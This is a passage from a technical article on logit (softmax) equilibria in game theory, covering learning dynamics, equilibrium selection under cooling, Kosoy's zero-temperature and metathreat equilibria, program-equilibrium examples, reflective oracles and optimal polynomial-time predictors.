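Row's free utility differs from L only in a term that Row cannot affect, so Row chooses p to maximise L. Likewise, Column chooses q to minimise L. Suppose (p, q) and (p′, q′) are both equilibria. Then

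L(p, q) ≥ L(p′, q) ≥ L(p′, q′) ≥ L(p, q′) ≥ L(p, q).

Row's best replies give the first and third inequalities, and Column's give the other two. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. But a softmax reply is strictly better than any alternative, so the first inequality would be strict if p and p′ differed, and the second would be strict if q and q′ differed. The two equilibria are therefore the same.

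Nash equilibria don't have this property. If every outcome gives both players a utility of 0, every combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but in the only logit equilibrium both players choose each of their actions with equal probability.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

Players who cannot solve the equations may still reach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly and adjusting. In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in 1951, each player counts its opponents' past actions and plays a best reply to their frequencies so far. With strict maximisers, the frequencies in matching pennies approach one half, but the players' behaviour never settles because in each round they choose whichever side currently looks better. Smooth fictitious play, also called stochastic fictitious play, replaces the best reply with a softmax reply. If the frequencies settle, the players' choice probabilities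 settle too.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, study where this process leads. After t rounds, one more observation moves the average by 1/(t + 1) of the distance between the new action and the old average. If x stands for the current frequencies and b(x) for the softmax replies to them, the expected change is (b(x) − x)/(t + 1). As the steps get smaller, the randomness averages out and the frequencies nearly follow the smooth motion

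dx/ds = b(x) − x,

where s grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds. This motion comes to rest only at logit equilibria.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove convergence results for four classes of games:

- In two-player zero-sum games, play converges to the unique equilibrium.
- In potential games, all the players' incentives come from a single shared payoff. Along the smooth motion, the shared payoff plus each player's T times its entropy keeps rising until it reaches an equilibrium.
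- In supermodular games, a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. Almost every starting point of the smooth motion leads to an equilibrium.
- The last class contains symmetric games with an evolutionarily stable strategy that uses every action. Such a strategy does better than any small group of mutants that invades a population playing it.

For zero-sum games, the proof rests on a quantity that keeps falling. With softmax replies, it is the total free utility that the players would lose by playing their past frequencies instead of replying to them. By the KL identity, this is the sum over the players of Tᵢ D(xᵢ‖bᵢ). Differentiating it along the smooth motion shows that it falls at the rate

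Σ Tᵢ [D(xᵢ‖bᵢ) + D(bᵢ‖xᵢ)],

which is at least the quantity itself. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−s). Since s is a logarithm, ten times as many rounds reduce it to a tenth or less, apart from random fluctuations.

A proof that the smooth motion settles does not show that the actual frequencies settle, because they also jump about. In Hofbauer and Sandholm's example, the smooth motion runs clockwise round a circle and stops at a single point. A random process can jump past that point and go round again, so it keeps visiting the whole circle. Their proofs have to rule out such loops.

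The results also cover some games that are not zero-sum as they stand. Convergence still holds if we multiply one player's payoffs by a positive number, or add amounts that depend only on that player's action or only on the others' actions. In the game with unequal prizes, for example, we can get Row's payoffs from ordinary matching pennies, where Row gets 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. We multiply those payoffs by 5, subtract 4 whenever Row plays Bottom, and add 4 whenever Column plays Left. Row's payoffs in the four cells are then 9, 0, 0 and 1.

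These results don't depend on Gumbel noise either. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that any hidden noise with a smooth enough distribution, in which every combination of errors is possible, gives the same choice probabilities as maximising expected payoff minus a suitable penalty that depends on those probabilities. This penalty replaces entropy in the proofs. Later work has extended the zero-sum result to games with a continuous range of actions, provided that payoffs are bounded and don't change too abruptly.

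In entropy-regularised learning, players adjust their strategies directly instead of counting past actions. At each step, a player shrinks the log-odds between two actions by a fraction ηT, where η is a small step size, and adds η times the utility gap between them. These two changes cancel when the log-odds equal the utility gap divided by T, which is the softmax rule.

With very small steps, this kind of learning also converges in two-player zero-sum games. Write p\* for the equilibrium, let both players have temperature T and add up the divergences D(pᵢ\*‖pᵢ). The payoff terms for the two players cancel, leaving a total that falls at the rate

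T Σ [D(pᵢ\*‖pᵢ) + D(pᵢ‖pᵢ\*)].

It therefore shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Tt), where t is now the number of steps times their size. In ordinary matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, strategies close to the even mix spiral towards it, completing a circuit every 12.6 units of time. At T = 0.2, each circuit reduces their distance from the even mix to about 8% of its previous value. Without the entropy term, the strategies circle for ever. A higher temperature speeds up learning, but in games like the one with unequal prizes it also moves the equilibrium away from Nash play.

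### A game in which play keeps cycling

Learning can fail to reach equilibrium even when there is only one. In a three-player version of matching pennies that Jordan published in 1993, each player shows heads or tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the only logit equilibrium at every temperature is for all three to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Hofbauer and Sandholm cite a proof by Benaïm and Hirsch that smooth fictitious play fails to converge to equilibrium in this game.

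Write xᵢ for the amount by which player i's frequency of heads exceeds one half. If player 2 moves to x₂, heads becomes better than tails for player 1 by 2x₂. Near one half, the softmax probability changes by 1/(4T) times the gap, so player 1's reply is x₂/(2T). The smooth motion close to the equilibrium is then

dx₁/ds = x₂/(2T) − x₁

dx₂/ds = x₃/(2T) − x₂

dx₃/ds = −x₁/(2T) − x₃.

These equations have a solution that circles the equilibrium while its distance from it changes at the rate 1/(4T) − 1. Above T = 0.25 the rate is negative and play spirals inwards. Below T = 0.25 play spirals outwards, because each player reacts so strongly to the next that a small imbalance grows as it passes round the ring. At T = 0.2, each turn near the equilibrium roughly doubles the distance from it. Each turn also takes much longer than the one before. A turn that begins at round 1,000 ends at about round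 18,000.

Switching to entropy-regularised learning does not help in this game, because its threshold is also 0.25. Since each player responds to only one opponent, the contraction argument guarantees that repeated softmax replies converge when T > M/4. M is 2 here, so the guarantee holds only above T = 0.5.

### Boltzmann weights on joint outcomes

The analogy with physics suggests another way to apply the exponential rule to a game. We could treat all the players as one system and give each joint outcome a probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is a single utility for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, U might be the sum of the two payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. The two methods give very different results at T = 1:

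| Outcome | Weights on joint outcomes | Logit equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 57% | 5% |
| Exactly one cooperates | 42% | 35% |
| Both defect | 1% | 60% |

Weighting joint outcomes assumes that the group has a common aim. It also makes the players' actions depend on each other. In this example, a player cooperates 95% of the time when the other defects but only 73% of the time when the other cooperates. Players who choose separately could not produce this pattern. Wolpert and colleagues mention applying maximum entropy to the whole joint distribution at once, but say that the constraints are difficult to choose.

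The two ideas are more closely related if the players share a utility function U. Their independent strategies can then be chosen so that the joint distribution has the smallest possible KL divergence from the Boltzmann distribution over outcomes. These strategies maximise the average of U plus T times the players' total entropy, and they form a logit equilibrium of the game in which everyone's payoff is U. Wolpert identifies this with mean-field theory in physics, which approximates interacting particles by independent ones. If both prisoners cared about the sum of their payoffs, they would each cooperate with probability 0.80 at T = 1.

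In *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games*, Madadi Asl and Sadeghi (2025) try to predict the probabilities of joint outcomes. They object that Boltzmann weights lead to definite choices as T approaches 0, although perfectly rational players sometimes have to mix. The weights do lead to definite choices when the gap in utility is fixed, but in a logit equilibrium the gap can shrink with T, so players may keep mixing. In matching pennies with unequal prizes at T = 0.1, Row prefers Top by only 0.043 and therefore plays it just 61% of the time.

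Their own formula doesn't put weights on joint outcomes directly. It starts from a player's Nash probability p\* for an action and moves it towards C, which is either 0 or 1:

p = p\* + (C − p\*) exp(−ΔE/T).

Here ΔE is the absolute difference between the player's expected payoffs from its two actions. The paper also divides the exponent by a scaling factor of 0.001, but its worked examples fit a factor of 1. With a Nash probability of 2/3 and T = 5, ΔE = 0.8 gives 0.10 if C = 0, and ΔE = 0.5 gives 0.97 if C = 1.

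Unlike a logit equilibrium, this method takes the Nash equilibrium as an input. Someone also has to supply ΔE, which in a logit equilibrium follows from the strategies. Even with both inputs, the method gives two predictions, one for each value of C. At high temperatures these approach 0 and 1 rather than one half. Madadi Asl and Sadeghi interpret this as an even chance of using either probability. The softmax rule gives an even choice at high temperatures without that interpretation.

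*A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principle that applies to a group as a whole, for collective behaviour that arises without central coordination. Such a principle can make quite different predictions from an equilibrium between separate players, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

### Free-energy equilibria

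In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) keep the players separate but broaden what each one optimises. Each player has one probability distribution for how it expects events to unfold and another that gives high probability to the courses of events it prefers. It chooses its strategy to bring the first distribution close to the second. In a free-energy equilibrium, no player can bring the two closer by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

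Hyland (2026), in *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, applies the new equilibrium concept to games with a single round of simultaneous choices. The paper proves that each player's strategy is then its softmax reply to the others, weighted by its reference distribution. If the reference distributions are uniform, this is the ordinary logit equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma at T = 1, each player cooperates with probability 0.23 when both reference distributions are uniform, and 0.64 when both put probability 0.9 on cooperating.

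Hyland and colleagues also propose studying cooperation by comparing these equilibria with the strategies that would be best for the players' combined free energies. In the prisoner's dilemma with even defaults and T = 1, each player's free utility is 2.16 in equilibrium. If both cooperated with probability 0.80, each would get 3.26, the best they could do jointly, but each would then gain by defecting more often. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, by Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025), reports a similar gap between individual and collective optimisation. In its model, each player minimises expected free energy, but the group as a whole does not necessarily do so.

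The equilibrium concepts differ in games with several rounds and hidden information. In these games, a player's strategy depends on everything it has observed, and its model of the game or of the other players may be wrong. Hyland's equilibrium results assume instead that every player knows the game and the others' strategies. Hyland also defines a version of equilibrium in which a shared random signal coordinates the players, and each player must decide whether to follow the plan before learning what it is. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a free-energy equilibrium in one-round games, but Hyland leaves open whether one always exists in these more general games.

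## What happens to the equilibria as the temperature falls

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. This coordination game has three Nash equilibria: both players always choose A, both always choose B, or both toss a fair coin. Thermalisers have one logit equilibrium in this game at high temperatures and three at low ones.

### One equilibrium becomes three

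If player 2 chooses A with probability q, A is worth q to player 1 and B is worth 1 − q, so A is better by 2q − 1. Player 1's reply p satisfies ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2q − 1)/T, and player 2's reply to p has the same form. Each player's reply rises with the other's probability of A. In equilibrium p and q must therefore be equal, since if p were larger than q, player 2 would be replying to the larger probability and q would have to be larger than p. This leaves one equation:

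ln(p/(1 − p)) = (2p − 1)/T.

Even play (p = 0.5) solves the equation at every temperature. As p increases from 0.5, the left side rises at a rate of 4 at first, then ever faster, while the right side rises at a constant rate of 2/T. If T is at least 0.5, 2/T is at most 4, so the left side stays larger and there is no other solution. If T is below 0.5, the right side is larger at first and the left side overtakes it exactly once, which gives one solution above p = 0.5 and, by symmetry, one below. The contraction argument also stops guaranteeing a single equilibrium at T = 0.5.

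| Temperature | Probability of A in each logit equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.24, 0.5 and 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5 and 0.99995 |

Below the threshold, choosing each action with probability 0.50 is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. At T = 0.25, if each player's probability of choosing A rises from 0.50 to 0.51, their replies raise it to about 0.52, then 0.54, and so on towards 0.98.

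### Limits of logit equilibria

A zero-temperature equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria along some sequence of temperatures that falls to zero. In Kosoy's definition, each player has its own temperature, and all must go to zero, though not necessarily at the same rate. Every finite game has at least one such limit, because a logit equilibrium exists at each temperature and any sequence of points in a closed and bounded set has a subsequence that converges (the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem).

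Every zero-temperature equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that, in the limit, a player's action b is worse than its action a by some amount g > 0. Expected utilities are continuous in the other players' probabilities, so b is worse by at least g/2 from some point in the sequence on. The odds of b against a are then at most exp(−g/(2T)), which goes to 0 as T does. So in the limit each player gives positive probability only to best replies, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

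Not every Nash equilibrium is a zero-temperature equilibrium. All three Nash equilibria of the matching game are, but in the earlier game where every outcome pays 0, every pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium and only even play is a zero-temperature equilibrium.

### Following the branch from even play

When a game has several zero-temperature equilibria, lowering the temperature can also select one of them. At very high temperatures there is only one logit equilibrium, in which players choose all their actions with nearly equal probability. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in generic games, meaning all but a negligible set of payoffs, following this equilibrium as T falls to zero leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

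*Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends the result to a wide class of noisy choice rules. Because the temperature can vary, the equilibrium conditions have one more unknown than equations. For almost all payoffs, their solutions form smooth curves that never cross or fork. The curve that begins at even play cannot stop partway or return to its start, so it must continue to a Nash equilibrium at zero temperature.

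The matching game is one of the exceptions. Its branch splits into three at T = 0.5, and each part leads to one of the three Nash equilibria. A small change in the payoffs removes this split. If matching on A pays 1.1 instead of 1, the branch shifts towards A from the start and ends with both players choosing A. The other two equilibria appear separately at about T = 0.44 and are not connected to this branch.

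Players who gradually become more precise may not be able to follow the branch. In some games it doubles back, so that T has to rise for a while before it can fall again. Players whose temperature only falls would have to jump to a different equilibrium at that point. Learning can also become unstable. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) starts from the idea that experience makes choices more accurate, and notes that in some games greater accuracy destabilises the process by which players respond to one another. It defines a barrier to learning as the highest accuracy up to which this process remains stable, and predicts the equilibrium at that accuracy. In the three-player matching game described earlier, smooth fictitious play becomes unstable below T = 0.25, so a barrier defined by that process would stop T from falling any further.

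### When cooling picks the risk-dominant equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten proposed a way to choose between the two pure equilibria of a coordination game. For each equilibrium, they multiply the two players' losses from switching alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. It's the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do.

Cooling often selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, and Turocy claimed in an earlier paper that it always does. In *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, Zhang (2012) found an error in Turocy's proof. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) confirm in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* that cooling does not always select this equilibrium.

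Here is a game with whole-number payoffs, scaled up from Zhang's normalised form. The players get nothing unless they match.

| | Both choose X | Both choose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 gets | 14 | 26 |
| Player 2 gets | 7 | 3 |
| Product | 98 | 78 |
| Sum | 21 | 29 |

Although X is risk-dominant, the branch of logit equilibria that starts at even play leads to Y as the temperature falls. Against an even mix, player 1 prefers Y by 6 and player 2 prefers X by only 2, so player 1 moves away from even play faster. At T = 10, the only logit equilibrium has player 1 choosing X with probability 0.37 and player 2 with probability 0.52. Player 2 prefers X only while player 1 chooses it with probability above 0.3. By T = 5, player 1's probability of X has fallen to 0.14, and player 2's has therefore fallen to 0.42. With further cooling, both players converge on Y.

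Zhang's theorem covers the games in which one equilibrium has both the larger product of losses and the larger sum. In these games, the branch leads to that equilibrium. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, reach the same conditions by another route. They map all the equilibria that are possible when both players follow the same noisy choice rule, which can have any shape as long as it responds to payoff differences and ignores the actions' labels. When the conditions on the product and sum hold, only one Nash equilibrium is connected to even play, and it is the risk-dominant one because it has the larger product.

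When product and sum disagree, the shape of the noise can matter, though not by much. Zhang and Hofbauer found that in a model with a logarithmic penalty, cooling selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the losses. In the example these sums are 6.4 for X and 6.8 for Y. The rule is also a good guide for softmax. If we fix player 2's payoffs and vary player 1's two prizes while keeping their total at 40, the square-root rule switches from X to Y when player 1's prize for Y passes 24.06. The logit branch switches at 24.02, and risk dominance at 28.

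Actions that no strict maximiser would take can also affect the selection. In a symmetric game that Zhang analyses, A earns 5 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 4 against B. Cooling leads to A. Now add an action C, with these payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 6 |

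C is worse than B whatever the opponent does, but adding it makes the branch lead to B. At high temperatures the players choose C about a third of the time, and B does very well against it. By the time they rarely choose C, both players have moved towards B. Zhang proves that in two-player symmetric games, adding a single action of this kind can make the branch lead to any strict symmetric equilibrium, one in which each player would lose by switching. A prediction based on the branch therefore depends on which bad actions the modeller includes in the game.

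### A weakly dominated action that survives

Game theorists have other ways of discarding implausible Nash equilibria, and in several of them they also assume that players occasionally make mistakes. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if each player's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to some sequence of ever rarer mistakes, with every action always possible. Myerson's stricter notion, proper equilibrium, also requires mistakes that lose a player more payoff to be far rarer than those that lose less. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which applies to games with several moves, the players' plans must form a Nash equilibrium from every point at which the rest of the game can be treated as a game in itself, including points that play never reaches.

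Kosoy states, without a proof, that every zero-temperature equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect, and believes that in finite games with several moves it is also subgame perfect. A game with two actions for each player contradicts both claims. Player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 chooses L | Player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 |
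| D | 1 | 0 |

U weakly dominates D, because D is never better than U and is worse against R. Any chance of R makes U the only best reply, so no trembling-hand perfect equilibrium gives D any probability.

A thermaliser in player 2's position chooses R with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(1/T)), which is about exp(−1/T) when T is small. D therefore costs player 1 only r, and if player 1 has the same temperature it chooses D with probability

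1/(1 + exp(r/T)).

As T falls, exp(−1/T) shrinks much faster than T, so r/T goes to 0 and the probability of D goes to one half. This probability is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.49 at T = 0.2 and 0.4999 at T = 0.1. In the limit, player 2 chooses L and player 1 chooses U or D with equal probability, which is a Nash equilibrium but not a trembling-hand perfect one.

A utility gap that stays fixed while T falls eventually rules out the worse action, but this gap vanishes faster than T does.

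The outcome changes if player 1 cools much faster than player 2. With player 2 at temperature 0.1, the probability of D is 0.499 when player 1 is at 0.01, but only 0.01 when player 1 is at 0.00001. If the ratio of the two temperatures stays fixed as they fall, the probability of D tends to one half. If player 1's temperature falls like exp(−2/T), where T is player 2's temperature, r divided by player 1's temperature grows without limit and the probability of D tends to 0. If player 1's temperature falls in proportion to r, the probability of D settles at a value between 0 and one half that depends on the constant of proportionality. Under Kosoy's definition, every probability of D from 0 to one half therefore occurs in some zero-temperature equilibrium.

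The tie between U and D against L arises naturally if player 2 moves first, L ends the game with 1 for each player, and player 1 chooses between U and D only after R. After R, player 1 gets 1 from U and 0 from D, so a subgame-perfect plan must be U. But when each thermaliser chooses a whole plan in advance, player 1 plans D half the time in the equal-temperature limit, which contradicts Kosoy's belief about subgame perfection. The problem does not arise if player 1 applies softmax only after R has happened, since D then gives 1 less than U and its odds against U are exp(−1/T). *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) defines a version of logit equilibrium that works this way.

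A plan that is rarely carried out can also persist as the temperature falls and change what players do. Zhang studies a game in which player 1 can pay to benefit player 2. If player 1 refuses, player 2 can pay to fine player 1. Suppose each action costs 1 and the fine is 5. Player 2 gains nothing by fining, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium player 2 never fines and player 1 never gives. Cooling instead leads to a limit in which player 1 always gives and player 2 plans to fine a refusal half the time. At T = 0.5, these probabilities are already 0.94 and 0.47. The plan costs player 2 almost nothing because refusals are so rare, but player 1 would lose 2.5 on average by refusing, compared with 1 by giving. By Zhang's approximation, cooling leads to this cooperative outcome when the two costs are equal and the fine is more than four times as large.

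### Programs that read each other

Kosoy wanted a refinement for games in which the players submit programs. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each program receives the other's text, runs for a limited time, during which it may toss coins, and then cooperates or defects. A "defectbot" defects against everything. A "cliquebot" cooperates if the other program begins with the same text as it does, and otherwise defects. Two cliquebots cooperate and form a Nash equilibrium, but two defectbots are also a Nash equilibrium, since nothing does better against a defectbot than defecting.

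The pair of defectbots seems unstable, because a cliquebot does equally well against a defectbot and better against another cliquebot. Trembling-hand perfection does not reliably discard the pair, since it asks only for one suitable sequence of mistakes, and we can choose mistakes that favour defectbots. Imagine a third program, a "patsy", that cooperates only with defectbots. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects, the program in each row earns:

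| | Against defectbot | Against cliquebot | Against patsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defectbot | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cliquebot | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patsy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a player who means to submit a defectbot submits a patsy by mistake one time in a thousand and a cliquebot one time in a million. Against this player, a defectbot earns about 1.004 and a cliquebot earns about 1.000002, so a defectbot is the best reply. The pair of defectbots is therefore trembling-hand perfect in this game.

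Mutual defection cannot be a zero-temperature equilibrium. Against a player who nearly always submits a defectbot, a patsy loses a full unit, so its probability is only about exp(−1/T). The advantage that patsies give to defectbots is then negligible compared with T. With equal temperatures, each player would be about as likely to submit a cliquebot as a defectbot, and once cliquebots are common they earn more. Cooling the players at different rates doesn't preserve mutual defection either, because each player would have to be far colder than the other. In this game, two cliquebots are the only zero-temperature equilibrium. Payoff gaps much smaller than T barely affect the thermaliser's output, which is why a weakly dominated action survived in the game with U and D and why mutual defection does not survive here.

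Kosoy believes, but does not prove, that in the full game, which includes every program up to some length, the pair of defectbots is trembling-hand perfect and is not a zero-temperature equilibrium.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked in a comment whether Kosoy's equilibria differ meaningfully from proper equilibria. Kosoy thought it plausible that they do not at zero temperature. At positive temperatures they are more rigid than the approximate equilibria used to define proper ones, but Kosoy was unsure whether that mattered. Kosoy added that the thermal definition extends naturally to games with infinitely many strategies, and had used it in one such game where proper equilibrium did not seem to be an easy substitute.

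The two concepts differ at zero temperature, even in small games, because a zero-temperature equilibrium can include D and a proper equilibrium never does. In the game with three programs, however, properness also discards the pair of defectbots. Choosing a patsy by mistake loses more utility than choosing a cliquebot, so patsies must be far rarer, and nothing then favours defectbots. Kosoy could therefore have used proper equilibrium to remove this unstable equilibrium, at least in the small version. Kosoy's other reason for the thermal version was that a natural decision theory could produce it.

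### The metathreat hierarchy

Removing the defectbots still leaves many poor equilibria. A cliquebot can be written to cooperate with its own kind with only some probability p. If p is 0.01, two such programs earn about 1.03 each, compared with 3 for full cooperation. Kosoy states that a pair of them is a zero-temperature equilibrium for any p above 0. Each cliquebot always defects against a program that differs in the relevant text, so switching to such a program lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount and becomes less likely as the temperature falls.

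Kosoy describes such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The lowest threat is to defect against anyone whose probability of cooperating is not p. The next is to defect against anyone who does not make the lowest threat, and so on. If the tower had a top, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it, and so on down to the lowest.

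The metathreat hierarchy has a top level. Level 0 is the original game. At level 1, a strategy is a rule for replying to the other player's action, and the rule may use m coin tosses. At level 2, a strategy is a rule for replying to the other player's level 1 rule, and each further level repeats the step. The outcome of two level 1 rules is the long-run frequencies of play when the players keep replying to each other's last action. Kosoy requires each rule to have at least one action that it might choose in reply to anything, which makes these frequencies independent of where the players start.

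A metathreat equilibrium is found by taking a zero-temperature equilibrium at the chosen level, translating it back into actions in the original game, and letting m grow. Kosoy again uses the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem to argue that one exists at every level.

For the prisoner's dilemma, Kosoy conjectures that mutual cooperation is the only metathreat equilibrium at level 1. The rules that produce it always answer cooperation with cooperation, but answer defection with cooperation with probability only 2⁻ᵐ, the smallest positive chance that m coin tosses allow. Two players with such rules end up cooperating permanently. With the payoffs above, each earns 3, while a player who always defects against such a rule earns only slightly more than 1. Even a small departure from the rule can lower a player's payoff considerably. If one player instead answers cooperation with defection with probability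 2⁻ᵐ and never cooperates after a defection, then for large m both players cooperate only about half the time, and that player earns about 2.25.

The result depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Kosoy notes that the cooperative rules are no longer an equilibrium if two players would do better on average by taking turns to exploit each other than by both cooperating, because each player then gains by cooperating slightly less often. With the payoffs above, taking turns gives an average of 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, the average would be 3.5 and the cooperative rules would not be an equilibrium.

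Kosoy leaves open whether the set of metathreat equilibria stops changing at high enough levels. It is also unknown whether the equilibria at high levels are always efficient, meaning no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off.

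## Agents with limited computation that predict one another

The equations for an equilibrium take the expected utility of each action as known. In a game, a player can only calculate these utilities by predicting the other players, who are trying to predict that player. Suppose two computer programs play matching pennies and each has the other's source code. If each program runs the other to see which side it will show before choosing its own, neither ever finishes.

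A deterministic program plays a pure strategy, and matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Two deterministic programs playing the game therefore cannot both predict each other correctly and play to win, however fast their computers are.

Mixed strategies remove the contradiction, but standard game theory doesn't explain how a program could arrive at them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains this by giving the programs an idealised device. Kosoy's construction replaces the device with estimates that a program can make in limited time.

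### Reflective oracles

In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imagined device that answers a program's queries. A reflective oracle takes a number p and a program M, which may itself query the oracle. It returns 1 if the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may return either value at random.

Random answers keep the oracle consistent when a program does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. When r is below one half, 1 − r is above it, so the oracle should return 1 every time. When r is above one half, the oracle should return 0 every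 time. Both cases contradict the assumed value of r, so only r = 1/2 is consistent.

An agent with two actions, 1 and 0, can decide with a single query. With utilities between 0 and 1, let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2,

which is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks whether E outputs 1 more than half the time, and takes the action that the oracle returns. E has to run the other players' programs, but each of those also makes just one query and stops, so there is no endless loop.

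In matching pennies, the first player only needs to ask whether the second shows heads more than half the time, and the second only needs to ask whether the first shows tails more than half the time. The only consistent answers are random ones that make both players show heads half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to the agents' queries meet the definition of a reflective oracle. They also show that every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. An extension of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that a reflective oracle exists.

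These agents are strict maximisers, and all the randomness in their play comes from the oracle. In matching pennies with unequal prizes, Column's two actions are equally good at the Nash equilibrium. Column plays Left one time in ten only because the oracle gives the answer that leads to Left one time in ten. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle also determines which one the agents play.

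### Why no program can replace the oracle

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, show that reflective oracles are not computable. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle returns 1 to any query. Another program could then calculate the oracle's answer about its own output, without querying the oracle, and output the opposite. This second program never randomises, so a correct oracle must answer with certainty, and an estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell a certain 1 from a certain 0. The oracle's answer about this program would therefore always be wrong.

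Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's answers. The program of Leike and colleagues lists all possible queries and assigns rough probabilities to the first few. It checks these for consistency by running the queried programs for a few steps. It then adds queries, steps and precision, going back to try other probabilities whenever it finds a contradiction. The guesses eventually reach any desired accuracy, but nobody can tell when, so an agent that must act by a deadline has no guarantee that its current guess is accurate.

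### Estimating what there is no time to compute

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts from a bet about whether the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is prime. A person in the street has all the information needed to answer and is uncertain only because they lack the time to factorise the number. They can still see that it is odd and check that neither 3 nor 5 divides it. Given how common primes of that size are, these checks put the chance that it is prime at a little over one in five. (It is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

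To judge such estimates, Kosoy draws questions x at random and averages the squared difference between the estimate P(x) and the true answer f(x). If 22% of similar numbers are prime, always answering 0.22 gives an average squared error of 0.17, while always answering 0 gives 0.22. P is an optimal predictor if, for every rival Q with comparable resources,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

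where ε becomes small as the questions get larger.

Optimality only means that no fast program could do much better, so an optimal predictor may still be very inaccurate. For example, cryptographers have constructed yes-or-no questions that, under standard assumptions, no fast program can answer noticeably better than by guessing. Always giving a probability of 1/2 is optimal for these questions.

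Optimal predictors exist for every problem of this kind if they can use advice, a short string that depends on the size of the question but not on the question itself. The proof takes the best program that fits in the string. Kosoy suggests thinking of advice as slow work done beforehand, which lets the predictor answer quickly later. For some problems, though, no program could find the right advice.

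A predictor can do without this help if it can generate, with little computation, example questions and unbiased estimates of their answers. It can then test every short program on the examples and use the one with the smallest error. In other cases, no optimal predictor exists without advice. Suppose the answer depends only on the size of the question, and no fast program can compute it. A rival that stores the answer for each size as one bit of advice would always be right. Kosoy shows that an optimal predictor has to nearly match any rival with a fixed amount of advice, and no predictor without advice can nearly match this one.

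Optimal predictors for the same problem also nearly agree. Under mild conditions, the average squared difference between two of them becomes small as the questions grow.

### A consistent system of predictors

Kosoy uses such predictors to build players in a forum post, *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*. CDT stands for causal decision theory, in which an agent compares its actions by what each would cause. Here, a player compares its actions while holding the other players' strategies fixed. The construction works as follows:

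1. Chance draws a problem x, which determines the payoffs. The players and their available actions are the same in every problem.
2. Each player's predictor estimates the expected utility of every action in problem x, given the other players' strategies.
3. Each player either takes the action with the highest estimate or applies softmax to the estimates.
4. The strategies that the predictors assume in step 2 are the ones that result from step 3.

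The last step makes the predictors depend on one another, because changing one player's predictor changes that player's choices and therefore the correct answers for everyone else's predictors. The predictors form an optimal predictor system if each is optimal when all of them are in use. Such a system is a fixed point, like an equilibrium, but it consists of estimates rather than strategies.

A predictor could fail to learn the value of an action that its player never takes. Kosoy prevents this by judging each predictor on all of its player's actions equally often. The predictor must therefore estimate even bad-looking actions well, meaning that no comparable predictor would do much better on average.

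### How well strict maximisers do

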